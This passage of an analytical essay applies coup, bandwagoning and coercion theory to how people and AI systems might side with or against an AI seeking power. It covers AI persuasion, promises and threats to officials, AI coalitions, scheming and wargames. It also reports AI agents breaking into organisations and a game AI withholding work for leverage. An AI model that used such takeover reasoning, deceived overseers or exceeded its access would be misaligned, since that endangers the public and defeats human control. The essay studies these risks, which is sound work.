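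Widespread forgery would make public signals noisier, as in the move from the middle column of the earlier table to the last. With public noise at 0.1, a regime of strength 0.6 falls or survives depending on the public signal. At 0.2 it falls whatever the signal, and real strength matters more again. An AI that flooded the world with fakes would make it harder for governments to rally people, but also harder for itself to bluff officials into believing that everyone else had already given in. The side with more real strength would gain. Defenders would have an advantage if they had agreed in advance on code words, meeting places and signed messages.

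A public alarm could also work against the people who raise it. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a regime whose supporters and opponents each have to coordinate. They find that both groups respond equally to public information, even if one group has much better private information. Well-informed people follow public news because they need to act with people who have no other information. A regime therefore can't reassure its supporters that it is strong without giving its opponents similar information. If a government announced that an AI had taken over several data centres and might be impossible to remove, some operators would cut the power, but others would conclude that resistance had failed. A government tempted by the AI's offers might hurry to accept them.

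The wording of an alarm might therefore matter almost as much as its timing. The king's broadcast worked partly because he announced the orders he had already given to commanders. An alarm that named the countries already disconnecting the AI's servers would give the others a reason to follow, while one that only described the danger might leave each country waiting for another to act. But Spanish officers all recognised the king as their commander-in-chief, and no one has that authority over the people who run data centres in a dozen countries.

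## Whether an AI's promises and threats would be believed

An operator who concludes that resistance has failed still has to guess how the AI would treat him if he went along with it. The colonel in the first section would never join generals who were sure to purge him, but he is more likely to be unsure what they will do. Call the reward for joining a coup that wins *R*, the penalty for having stayed loyal to a president who falls *P*, and the penalty for joining a coup that fails *F*. Suppose he also sees a chance *q* that the generals, once secure, will treat the officers who joined them just as badly as those who resisted. He should then join if he puts the coup's chance of winning above

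*F* / (*F* + (1 − *q*)(*R* + *P*))

In his table, *R* and *P* were each 10 and *F* was 30, so the result is still 60% if he trusts the generals completely. Distrust weakens their promise and their threat in the same proportion, because his choice depends only on the difference between how they treat the two groups.

| Chance that they turn on him anyway | Threshold if the penalty for resisting is 10 | Threshold if it is 40 |
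| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 67% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% | 75% |
| 100% | He never joins | He never joins |

A harsh penalty helps the generals as long as he trusts them. But if it also convinces him that they are 80% likely to turn on him whatever he does, his threshold rises from 60% to 75%, and a milder penalty would have served them better.

People have reason to join a likely winner only if it can reward and punish them, can tell who joined from who resisted, and will keep its word after it stops needing them. Generals leading a coup control promotions and prisons and know which battalions joined them, so officers mostly have to worry about whether the generals will keep their word.

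### Savage juntas

Capozza's *When Coups Win*, a 2026 working paper, makes the fear of purges central to a model of coups. Its conclusions about purges follow from the model's assumptions. An officer's weight in the model comes from his weapons, his command and his closeness to the seat of power, so adding people who have none of these does not improve a coup's chances.

Capozza's fence-sitters commit early, unlike the governments in the volunteer's dilemma, which leave the risk to others. The winners purge the losers, so nobody else's effort protects an officer who ends up on the wrong side. A reputation for savagery therefore helps whoever has it, up to a point. Beyond that point, officers fear a junta too much for joining it to be worthwhile. Purges also hurt the ruler who carries them out, presumably because he loses people he could have used. At the extreme, nobody attempts a coup, because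 control of the state has become worthless.

Capozza also concludes that selective terror protects a regime and indiscriminate terror brings it down. The colonel's table might explain why. In it, he gets 0 for staying loyal to a president who survives. If he expects that president to purge loyal officers too, lowering this payoff to −20, his threshold for joining the coup drops from 60% to 33%. If he expects −30, the same as a failed plotter, he should join however poor the coup's chances are.

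According to the Chinese historian Sima Qian, heavy rain in 209 BC delayed 900 conscripts on their way to a frontier post of the Qin dynasty, which had conquered its six rivals by 221 BC. He wrote that arriving late and rebelling were both punishable by death, so two of the conscripts' leaders persuaded them to rebel. Others joined, and the dynasty fell within three years. Legal documents that archaeologists found in 1975 prescribe only fines for conscripted labourers who arrived late, so the leaders may have exaggerated the danger, but they only needed the men to believe them.

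In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2004) argues that violence against people for belonging to a group, whatever they have done, backfires under quite common conditions.

### What dictators do with their helpers

Dictators do turn on the people who helped them, but less often than those people might expect. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) followed 289 members of 32 juntas, cabinets and party committees that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted a purge only if the dictator expelled someone from the ruling body and stripped him of every other powerful post. That happened to 31 people, about 11%.

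| | Members | Purged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military and security men who were key plotters | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Other military and security men | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilians who were key plotters | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Other civilians | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Goldring and Matthews explain the pattern by how useful and how dangerous each man is to the dictator. A dictator needs armed men against protesters and foreign enemies, so he is slow to get rid of them. But a general who has overthrown one ruler might overthrow the next, and he has a strong claim to a share of power. They expected civilian plotters to be in the most danger. The data don't support this, but there were only nine civilian plotters, five of them leaders of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. They didn't choose the 32 bodies at random, and they describe their results as associations.

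General Hardan al-Tikriti helped lead the 1968 coup that made Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr president of Iraq, and became defence minister. Al-Bakr soon dismissed and exiled him, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait. Salih Ammash, another leader of the coup, became interior minister and was then sent abroad as an ambassador. Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, stayed, and in 1979 he forced al-Bakr to hand over all his posts.

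Purges at these rates would hardly stop a bandwagon. If being purged is no worse for the colonel than having resisted a successful coup, a 17% risk of it raises his threshold for joining from 60% to 64%. The true risk may be higher, because some of the 32 bodies lasted only a few days, which left little time to purge anyone. The study also leaves out the many officers who joined a coup and never got a seat.

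Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators purge their rivals when those rivals are temporarily weak. A dictator has the most reason to purge when he fears a coup, but the purge may then provoke one. Suppose a counter-coup would succeed 20% of the time now, because the takeover has just shown how many officers back the new ruler, and 40% of the time in two years, when that impression has faded. The ruler can dismiss enough officers now to cut the later figure to 20%, which makes his rivals' temporary weakness last. The remaining officers will put up with it, since they would do no better by fighting now.

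Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Leaders who had come to power by coup were most likely to purge their armed forces at the start of their rule, and for about six years they were more likely to do so than other leaders. The pattern holds when Sudduth excludes officers removed for their links to the old government. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had put him in power. One of them, Major el Atta, launched a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry's side executed him.

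In the same model, officers who expect to become weaker for some reason other than a purge strike at once, since they will never have a better chance. An AI's human helpers could be in that position. If they had a 50% chance of stopping it today and a 5% chance once robots had taken over their work, they would do best to break with it today. Junta members can hope to recover their influence in a few years, but people whose work had been automated probably couldn't. People who foresaw this might never agree to help the AI, though they would need to foresee it early, and few could stop the AI alone.

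### Promises that expire

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, often unspoken, that those who comply will be left alone. The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks this is why strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time, as he writes in *The Art of Coercion*. The more they do to make a threat credible, the less their targets believe that giving in will spare them.

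An AI would have a version of this problem that changed as it grew:

| | While it needs millions of people | Once it needs nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise to treat helpers well | Fairly believable, since it would lose their work | Depends on what it happens to want |
| Threat to kill nearly everyone | Doubtful, since its own power supply would fail | Believable |
| Threat to kill one leader | Believable | Believable |

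People would thus start to believe an AI's most frightening threats at about the time they stopped believing its promises. The main exception is an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway. It would have nothing left to protect, so a government might take its threats seriously even while the AI still needed human labour to run its servers.

The dictators Goldring and Matthews study keep some helpers because they need them and purge others because they fear them. An AI that had won completely might have neither motive. Shulman fairly points out that it could treat its helpers well with a small share of its resources, so even a slight preference could decide whether it kept its word or used the land and energy for something else. Nobody can yet read an AI's aims reliably from its inner workings, and a system that had hidden its aims from its developers would already have shown that it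 was willing to deceive people.

An AI might keep its promises for a while to protect its reputation. If it had one government on its side and wanted a second, it would have good reason to treat the first one well. That reason would last only until it had all the governments it needed.

A record of broken promises doesn't always prevent a deal, though. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, describes how Muammar Gaddafi suspected in 2003 that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. The two governments spent months persuading him otherwise, and he gave up his nuclear programme. Eight years later NATO helped to overthrow him. Iran had watched this happen but still accepted limits on its own programme in 2015.

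According to Pauly, even a sincere coercer may end up punishing people who complied. The coercer may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so that yielding on one brings no relief. Allies may carry out the punishment without the coercer, or the concession may reveal something that makes the coercer want more. A country that surrendered to one AI could still be attacked by another system, or by human factions working with the first. The country would have less reason to worry about giving away secrets if the AI had already read its files. The Americans and British reassured Gaddafi partly by showing him how much they already knew.

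### A threat to everyone

If people expected an AI to kill everybody once it had won, *q* in the colonel's formula would be 1 and he would never join.

People who see no way to escape punishment may even fight against hopeless odds. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in 1941. Japan offered concessions in August and September, and President Franklin Roosevelt replied by adding conditions. On 26 November the Americans added ten more demands. Japan's leaders knew the United States was much stronger, but they had concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked. Pauly accepts that the government's fanaticism also helps to explain the decision.

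But an AI that would eventually kill everyone could still treat its helpers better for a time. Take an official who would live another 40 years if the AI failed. If he resists and the AI wins, it kills him at once. If he helps and it wins, it lets him live for ten years. If he helps and it fails, he spends ten of his 40 years in prison, which he counts as lost. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, helping gives him 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) years and resisting gives him 40(1 − *p*). He should help once he thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to win, even though he is certain it would eventually kill him if it won. Concern for his children's safety wouldn't change this, because one official's choice hardly affects whether the AI wins.

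It would change if he were the president of a country whose help would raise the AI's chance from 50% to 80%. He could expect 20 years if he refused and only 14 if he helped, even without counting anyone else's life. The allies most useful to an AI would therefore have the most reason to refuse, provided they understood what it would do later.

### Desperate and short-sighted allies

Some of them would accept anyway. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. After a week only about 300 victims had paid, according to Pauly. Many victims doubted they would get their files back, and they were right, since the hackers made little effort to restore them. Ransomware victims are more likely to pay if the price is low, an insurer covers it, or they can't wait, as with hospitals.

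Heads of government can be in the hospital's position. A ruler who expects rebels to take his capital next month has little to lose from an AI that might betray him in five years. Old age can have a similar effect. If the president in the example had only ten years to live, a betrayal ten years after the victory would not affect him. If failure meant prison for the rest of his life, he could expect eight years outside prison by helping and five by refusing. He might still refuse for the sake of his country, but refusing would no longer be in his own interest.

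The AI could also avoid the question of trust initially by delivering its side of a deal before the government does anything in return. A government can test a vaccine on volunteers or build an engine from the drawings, and both would still work if the AI later turned against it. Software for air defences would be riskier to accept, because the government might not be able to find out what else the software did. Delivering first is also risky for the AI, because the government could take the vaccine and then refuse to switch on the servers the AI wanted in return, so both sides would probably prefer a series of small exchanges.

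Small exchanges have their own danger. Suppose a government gains 5 from each year's trade with an AI and would lose 100 if the AI betrayed it. Trading for another year is worthwhile as long as the chance of betrayal that year is below 5%. While the AI still needs the government's workers, that chance might be 1%. By the time it passed 5%, the AI might have enough factories that ending the trade would no longer protect anyone. A careful government would have to stop while the trade still looked worthwhile, and its rivals might keep trading.

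An AI would say that a rival was about to accept its offer whether or not this was true, so governments should give the claim alone little weight. Evidence would be harder to dismiss, especially a sudden improvement in the rival's missiles. Governments that inspected each other's data centres would be harder to fool than those that relied on what the AI told them.

The AI would also need only its least cautious potential partner to accept. If each of 20 governments had a 10% chance of accepting, and they decided independently, at least one would accept 88% of the time. Cutting each government's chance to 2% would reduce the chance that at least one accepts to 33%. In Capozza's model of coups, numbers alone likewise have no value. An AI might gain more from one general with an airfield, or from the person who controls access to a large data centre, than from a million sympathisers.

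Winning one ally would not necessarily start a bandwagon. If the deal stayed secret, other governments wouldn't know that anyone had joined, so it would give them no reason to follow. If the AI announced the deal to win over the next government, it would expose its partner to sanctions or air strikes, perhaps before the partner was strong enough to deter them.

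## How people and institutions have responded to AI so far

No AI is known to have offered a government such a deal, and none has openly tried to seize power. Nobody has yet had to choose between an AI and its opponents, so all the evidence on how people would choose is indirect. Some of it comes from real choices with careers and money at stake, and some from surveys and games.

| Evidence | What the people choosing had at stake | The AI's part | How much it shows |
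| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff revolt at OpenAI, 2023 | Jobs and shares | None | A fair amount about how fast allegiance can tip inside an AI company, nothing about loyalty to an AI |
| Reactions to break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Revenue, reputation, security | It caused the crisis but sought no allies | A fair amount about whether institutions act together |
| Persuasion experiments, 2026 | Up to £1 | It did the persuading | A fair amount about short conversations, little about dangerous choices |
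| Campaign to keep GPT-4o, 2025–26 | A favourite product | People campaigned to keep it | Little |
| Surveys | Nothing | None | Very little |
| Tabletop exercises | Nothing | A human played it, or nobody did | Little |

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had the legal power to do this because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They said he would stay on as president, but he resigned the same day, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* (2023).

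Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night the directors replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with an outsider. Hours later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. By early Monday about 500 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

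The number of OpenAI employees threatening to quit unless the board resigned rose throughout the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) gives the first figure, McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* gives the times of later ones, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the last.

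| Monday 20 November | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early morning | 505 | 66% |
| 11:45 am | Over 650 | 84% |
| 2:11 pm | Over 700 | 91% |
| 6:58 pm | Over 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Officers in a coup rarely have a running count like this. But the published figures start at two-thirds, so they don't cover the early hours, when the letter could still have stalled. Business Insider reported that December that long-serving staff began calling colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and quoted an employee as saying that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. If so, many signatories were threatening to do something they hoped to avoid. The threat worked only if nearly everyone made it, because the directors could replace ten engineers but not 700. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Noam Brown, a researcher who signed,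 wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back.

Microsoft's offer made signing much safer. The colonel in the first section needed a 60% chance of success because he would lose 30 if he joined a failed coup. An employee who signed and lost could probably have taken a similar job at Microsoft. If that cut the loss from 30 to 2, a 9% chance of success would have been enough.

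Fear of ending up on the losing side was only one possible motive for signing. Many OpenAI employees admired Altman. They also owned shares, and his dismissal endangered a planned sale of those shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. We can't tell from the signatures how many people would have signed without seeing their colleagues do so.

Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, switched sides. He sat on the board and, according to Fortune (2023), was widely believed to have led the move against Altman. On Monday he said he regretted it and signed the letter. That left three directors who still had the legal authority to run the company but almost no employees willing to work for them.

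Late on Tuesday the two sides announced that Altman would return under a compromise. Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, stayed on the board with two new members. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. It ended in March 2024 without finding grounds for his removal, and he rejoined the board. Allegiance had shifted to Altman within a day, and the compromise over power lasted less than four months.

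The 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows that the legal right to stop an AI company may be of little use if its staff refuse to go along. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A board trying to shut down a dangerous but profitable system might take the same position, and a rival could offer the company's engineers jobs that same weekend. But OpenAI's staff had no evidence that one of their own systems was out of control, and such evidence might have split them. Both sides were also human, so the crisis doesn't show whether people would follow an AI.

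### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of the month Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The agents didn't ask outsiders for help, so nobody had to choose a side, but companies and governments had to decide whether to interrupt valuable work and whether to do it together.

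OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours, the Associated Press reported, and days later shelved the public release of its next model, according to Reuters.

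The companies gave something up by pausing, which makes the pauses better evidence than statements of concern. But each company was responding mainly to its own incidents, on its own timetable, and the companies kept competing. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model six days after it restarted its largest training run. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to coordinate its pace, Altman agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

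Governments mostly talked and investigated. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Four days later President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

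Institutions therefore drew somewhat closer together while continuing to compete. The accord came about eleven weeks after the attack, which is quick for diplomacy but very slow compared with a coup. The delay in disclosing the probes of government sites also matters, because officials who learn of an incident weeks later can't respond together while it is happening. An AI that wanted power would also have something to offer those who helped it, so the calm of 2026 is weak evidence of how companies or states would behave once one of them had a private reason to defect.

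### Attachment to a chatbot

Some people have already taken an AI's side without any prospect of reward. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and some described the model as a friend or a partner. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying customers, and it was back within a week. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it anyway.

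These people were not bandwagoning, since they supported a model that was losing. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds were close to zero. In his model, crowds often fail to riot because nobody is willing to go first, and an AI with devoted users would not have that problem. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people.

But the campaigners were customers asking for a product, and they usually risked no more than some ridicule. OpenAI could easily give in to them in 2025 and ignore them in 2026. Capozza's model of coups implies that a single engineer with the same attachment and access to the company's servers might matter more than all of them. The campaign doesn't show how common such engineers are.

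Surveys give larger numbers but even weaker evidence. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. They reported in *European Tech Insights* that 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of British respondents were against. Support reached 75% in China. The answers probably reflect what people think of their politicians as much as what they think of AI, and respondents gave up nothing by answering. The survey also predates ChatGPT. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life, and half were more concerned than excited, while only one in ten was more excited than concerned.

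### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

If an AI could change people's minds, it would not have to rely on those who already liked it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

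| Persuader | Points gained, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a good chance against AI in a test of persuasion. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after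 talking to a human, depending on the group.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made an average of 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

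In the fourth experiment the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading would matter a lot in an election campaign, but a coup is over in days, so an officer's change of mind needs to last only an evening.

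Suppose, as an illustration, that a conversation could raise an officer's estimate of a coup's chances by as much as conversations raised agreement in the experiments. A colonel who started at 50% would reach 63% after talking to an AI, which is enough for him to join, but only 58% after talking to an elite debater. An AI could also talk to every colonel at once, whereas King Juan Carlos needed most of an evening to telephone his commanders.

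There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to real officers. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose, and nobody was arguing the other side. An officer would also hear from his government, which might have an equally persuasive AI. Like tweets, private conversations don't create common knowledge, and a colonel who knew that the AI could tell each officer something different would have reason to discount its claim that the others had all agreed. This kind of persuasion might work better on one person with sole control of something important, who doesn't need to know what anybody else will do.

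Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even a very persuasive AI must first reach its targets and hold their attention. But heads of government and generals increasingly use AI tools in their work, and an AI that already advises them has their attention.

### Playing out a loss of control

Some researchers have simulated struggles for power involving AI, since no real one has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game run four times at RAND, an American research organisation, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

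In the first round of the game, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones and water and power systems against the public and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own, had spread through computer networks worldwide and were taking over factories.

At first, the players wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan if China was responsible, or to get China's help in locking down networks if an AI was. They didn't think they could do both. Once they knew an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to attack it, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. All four also thought cooperation with China was vital and wanted a private channel set up in advance. The channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could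 serve that purpose if officials on both sides would use it in a crisis.

Nobody bargained with the AI, because it never communicated. The players wanted to understand its motives so that they could talk to it. The game ended after they made their recommendations, so nobody found out whether the attack would have worked.

These officials' first instinct was to balance against the AI, which fits Walt's view that states unite against whatever threatens them most. But the game gave them little reason to do anything else. Everyone played for the same government, the AI had visibly killed Americans, and it made no offers. It would have been a much harder test if a player had represented a weaker state and received a private message from the AI. In two of the groups, some players wanted civilians to destroy suspect machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed.

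In a role-playing exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, a player takes the role of the AI. The project's *About Us* page offers the exercise to other groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the American president, his chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's goals, and the result was an AI that wasn't malicious but would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

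The endings of these games have varied widely. In one, the American government took the danger seriously and led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil bandwagoned with the Americans because they were afraid to oppose them. In another game, China was the government that took the danger seriously, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power than the United States and nothing to offer an American government that expected to win the race. The AI systems needed few declared supporters, since every important player was taking advice from an AI by then.

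Players have sometimes bargained with the AI too. In one game, an American AI refused to do more research until the company that built it gave control to people the AI trusted, though it was still willing to sabotage China's work. This was closer to a strike than a coup, and it gave the AI a say in a human power struggle without any threat of violence.

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about competing AI developers and governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran it 43 times over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

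These games can't be used to estimate the odds of a takeover. The designers decide how persuasive the AI is and how much time remains, and the game that China lost began only about nine months before the arrival of superintelligent AI. Players also risk nothing by being brave, and a human playing the part of an AI can't use strategies that only a much cleverer system would think of. Comparing the two games with opposite endings is still useful, because their set-ups differed mainly in which government was worried. The comparison suggests that a single strong state could matter more than the number of countries on each side, but two games are far too few to establish this.

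## Whether AI systems would act as one side

The game that China lost might have gone differently if the AI systems advising the players had disagreed with each other. An AI that noticed another one seizing power could, like an undecided officer in a coup, warn people, carry on working, or join in. AI systems can exchange messages much faster than officers can, so they might all decide what to do before any official knew they were deciding.

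### Reasons to unite

Many of these systems would be copies of each other, because a company trains a model once and then runs thousands of copies with the same weights (the numbers that training sets). Suppose every officer in an army were an exact copy of the colonel in the first section. If they all joined the coup, it would succeed and each would gain 10, whereas each would get 0 if they all stayed loyal. A colonel who believed the others would choose whatever he chose would therefore join, even if he had first thought the coup was hopeless. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should reason this way, since his choice doesn't cause theirs. But copies that receive the same news will probably react alike whether or not they think about each other.

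Different models might also have similar aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI might perform well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He calls this scheming, and put its probability at about 25% for a system that was somewhat better than humans, had goals of its own and had gone through the standard training of the time. In the usual story, the AI behaves well so that training won't change its aims. Carlsmith also considers AIs that cooperate despite having different values, have similar values by default, or favour power for AIs in general. He thinks several of these stories are more speculative or require more specific goals. Of these, similar values and cooperation worry him most.

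An AI would be more willing to wait if its possible replacements shared its values. In the earlier example, an AI that faced a 20% risk of replacement each year did best by striking immediately. If half of the possible replacements had the same aims, the risk to those aims would be only 10% a year, and waiting would be better.

A forum post, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that even AIs with conflicting values would ally against people. It suggests that very capable AIs might come to trust each other by predicting each other's choices, inspecting each other's code, or jointly building a successor that blended their values. But its main argument is that AIs could negotiate with each other far more often, and with fewer misunderstandings, than they could with people. The post compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers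 off against each other. The powers meet each other many times between meetings with the tribe, so they discover what it is doing, make each other better offers and exploit it together, although they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

### Reasons to stay apart

Easy communication doesn't guarantee a lasting deal. The Afghan commanders Christia studied could talk to each other easily, but they broke one alliance after another because nobody could make the winners keep their promises. AIs might solve this problem by inspecting each other's code, but only if they could work out a system's aims from its inner workings, which their developers can't yet do reliably.

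Riker's theory of small coalitions also gives an AI a reason to prefer human partners. Suppose one group of AIs holds 45% of the world's power, a rival group holds 35% and humans hold 20%, and the winners share everything in proportion to what they brought. The weaker group would get 44% by winning with the stronger one and 64% by winning with humans. Humans are the better partner here because they have less power, but if the stronger group held more than 50%, the weaker group and humans together would be outweighed.

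A commenter on the forum post expected AIs that partly shared human values to form a coalition around humanity, because they would have those values in common. The commenter expected the remaining AIs to then ally out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The post assumes that none of the AIs cares about people, so the disagreement is largely about what mix of AIs developers will have built. Barnett, who expects AIs to trade under law, also rejects the assumption that they would form one group.

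Whether AIs act as one side may also depend on how capable they are. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal discussed further below, points out that an AI about as capable as a person could not seize power even with the help of every other AI of its time. It could only help a future system do so, and it would know nothing about that system and have no promises from it. Humans would be easier to deal with, since it could talk to them and read what they had promised. Much more capable AIs, able to take over together, might find each other easier to trust. One company's systems could therefore start out divided and unite as they became more capable.

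### Tipping among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how groups of AI agents settle on a common choice. They used the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. In this version, the names were letters of the alphabet. Players gained 100 points each if their letters matched and lost 50 each if they didn't. Each agent was a copy of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and saw only the results of its last five meetings. The instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

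Each group of 24 AI agents, given ten letters to choose from, settled on a single letter, and groups in three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, even in models whose individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The agents changed letters readily. In one model, an agent that failed to match its partner in its first meeting switched letters 97% of the time.

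The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group adopted their letter. In experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed. Among the AI agents, the necessary share ranged from 2%, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. With one model, groups that had settled on the less popular letter drifted to the other one without any committed agents.

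Critics objected that the models might only be repeating what they had learned from their training data, and that agents would trivially repeat a word that had just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these objections overlook how groups developed preferences their members did not have individually, and how small committed minorities overturned choices the groups had settled on.

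Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, repeated the game with other AI models and used a mathematical model to predict what very large groups would do. The share of committed members needed to change a group's choice depended heavily on which two options were competing. With one AI model, a committed 3% could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%.

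| | Flint Ashery and colleagues | Flint and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, a DeepSeek model |
| Group size | 24, or 48 for Llama 3 | Very large, by calculation |
| Memory | Five meetings, or three for Llama 3 | Three meetings |
| Options | Letters | Words for emotions, colours and shapes, and letters |
| Easiest change | Happened unaided | Happened unaided |
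| Hardest change | Needed 67% | Impossible at any share |

Flint and colleagues also found that when a direct attempt would fail, a committed group could sometimes succeed by first moving everyone to an intermediate word and then from there to its real target. In one case, this made possible a change that was impossible directly. However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes took less total effort than the direct one. The group could also promote an intermediate word only briefly before switching to its target, but if it switched too late, everyone might settle on the intermediate word.

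An AI that would refuse to help with a takeover might similarly agree to smaller things first, such as secretly sharing notes with other systems and then covering up those systems' mistakes. The experiments don't test this, but they suggest that a group's resistance to one direct appeal may be weak evidence of what it could eventually agree to.

### How far the game resembles choosing sides

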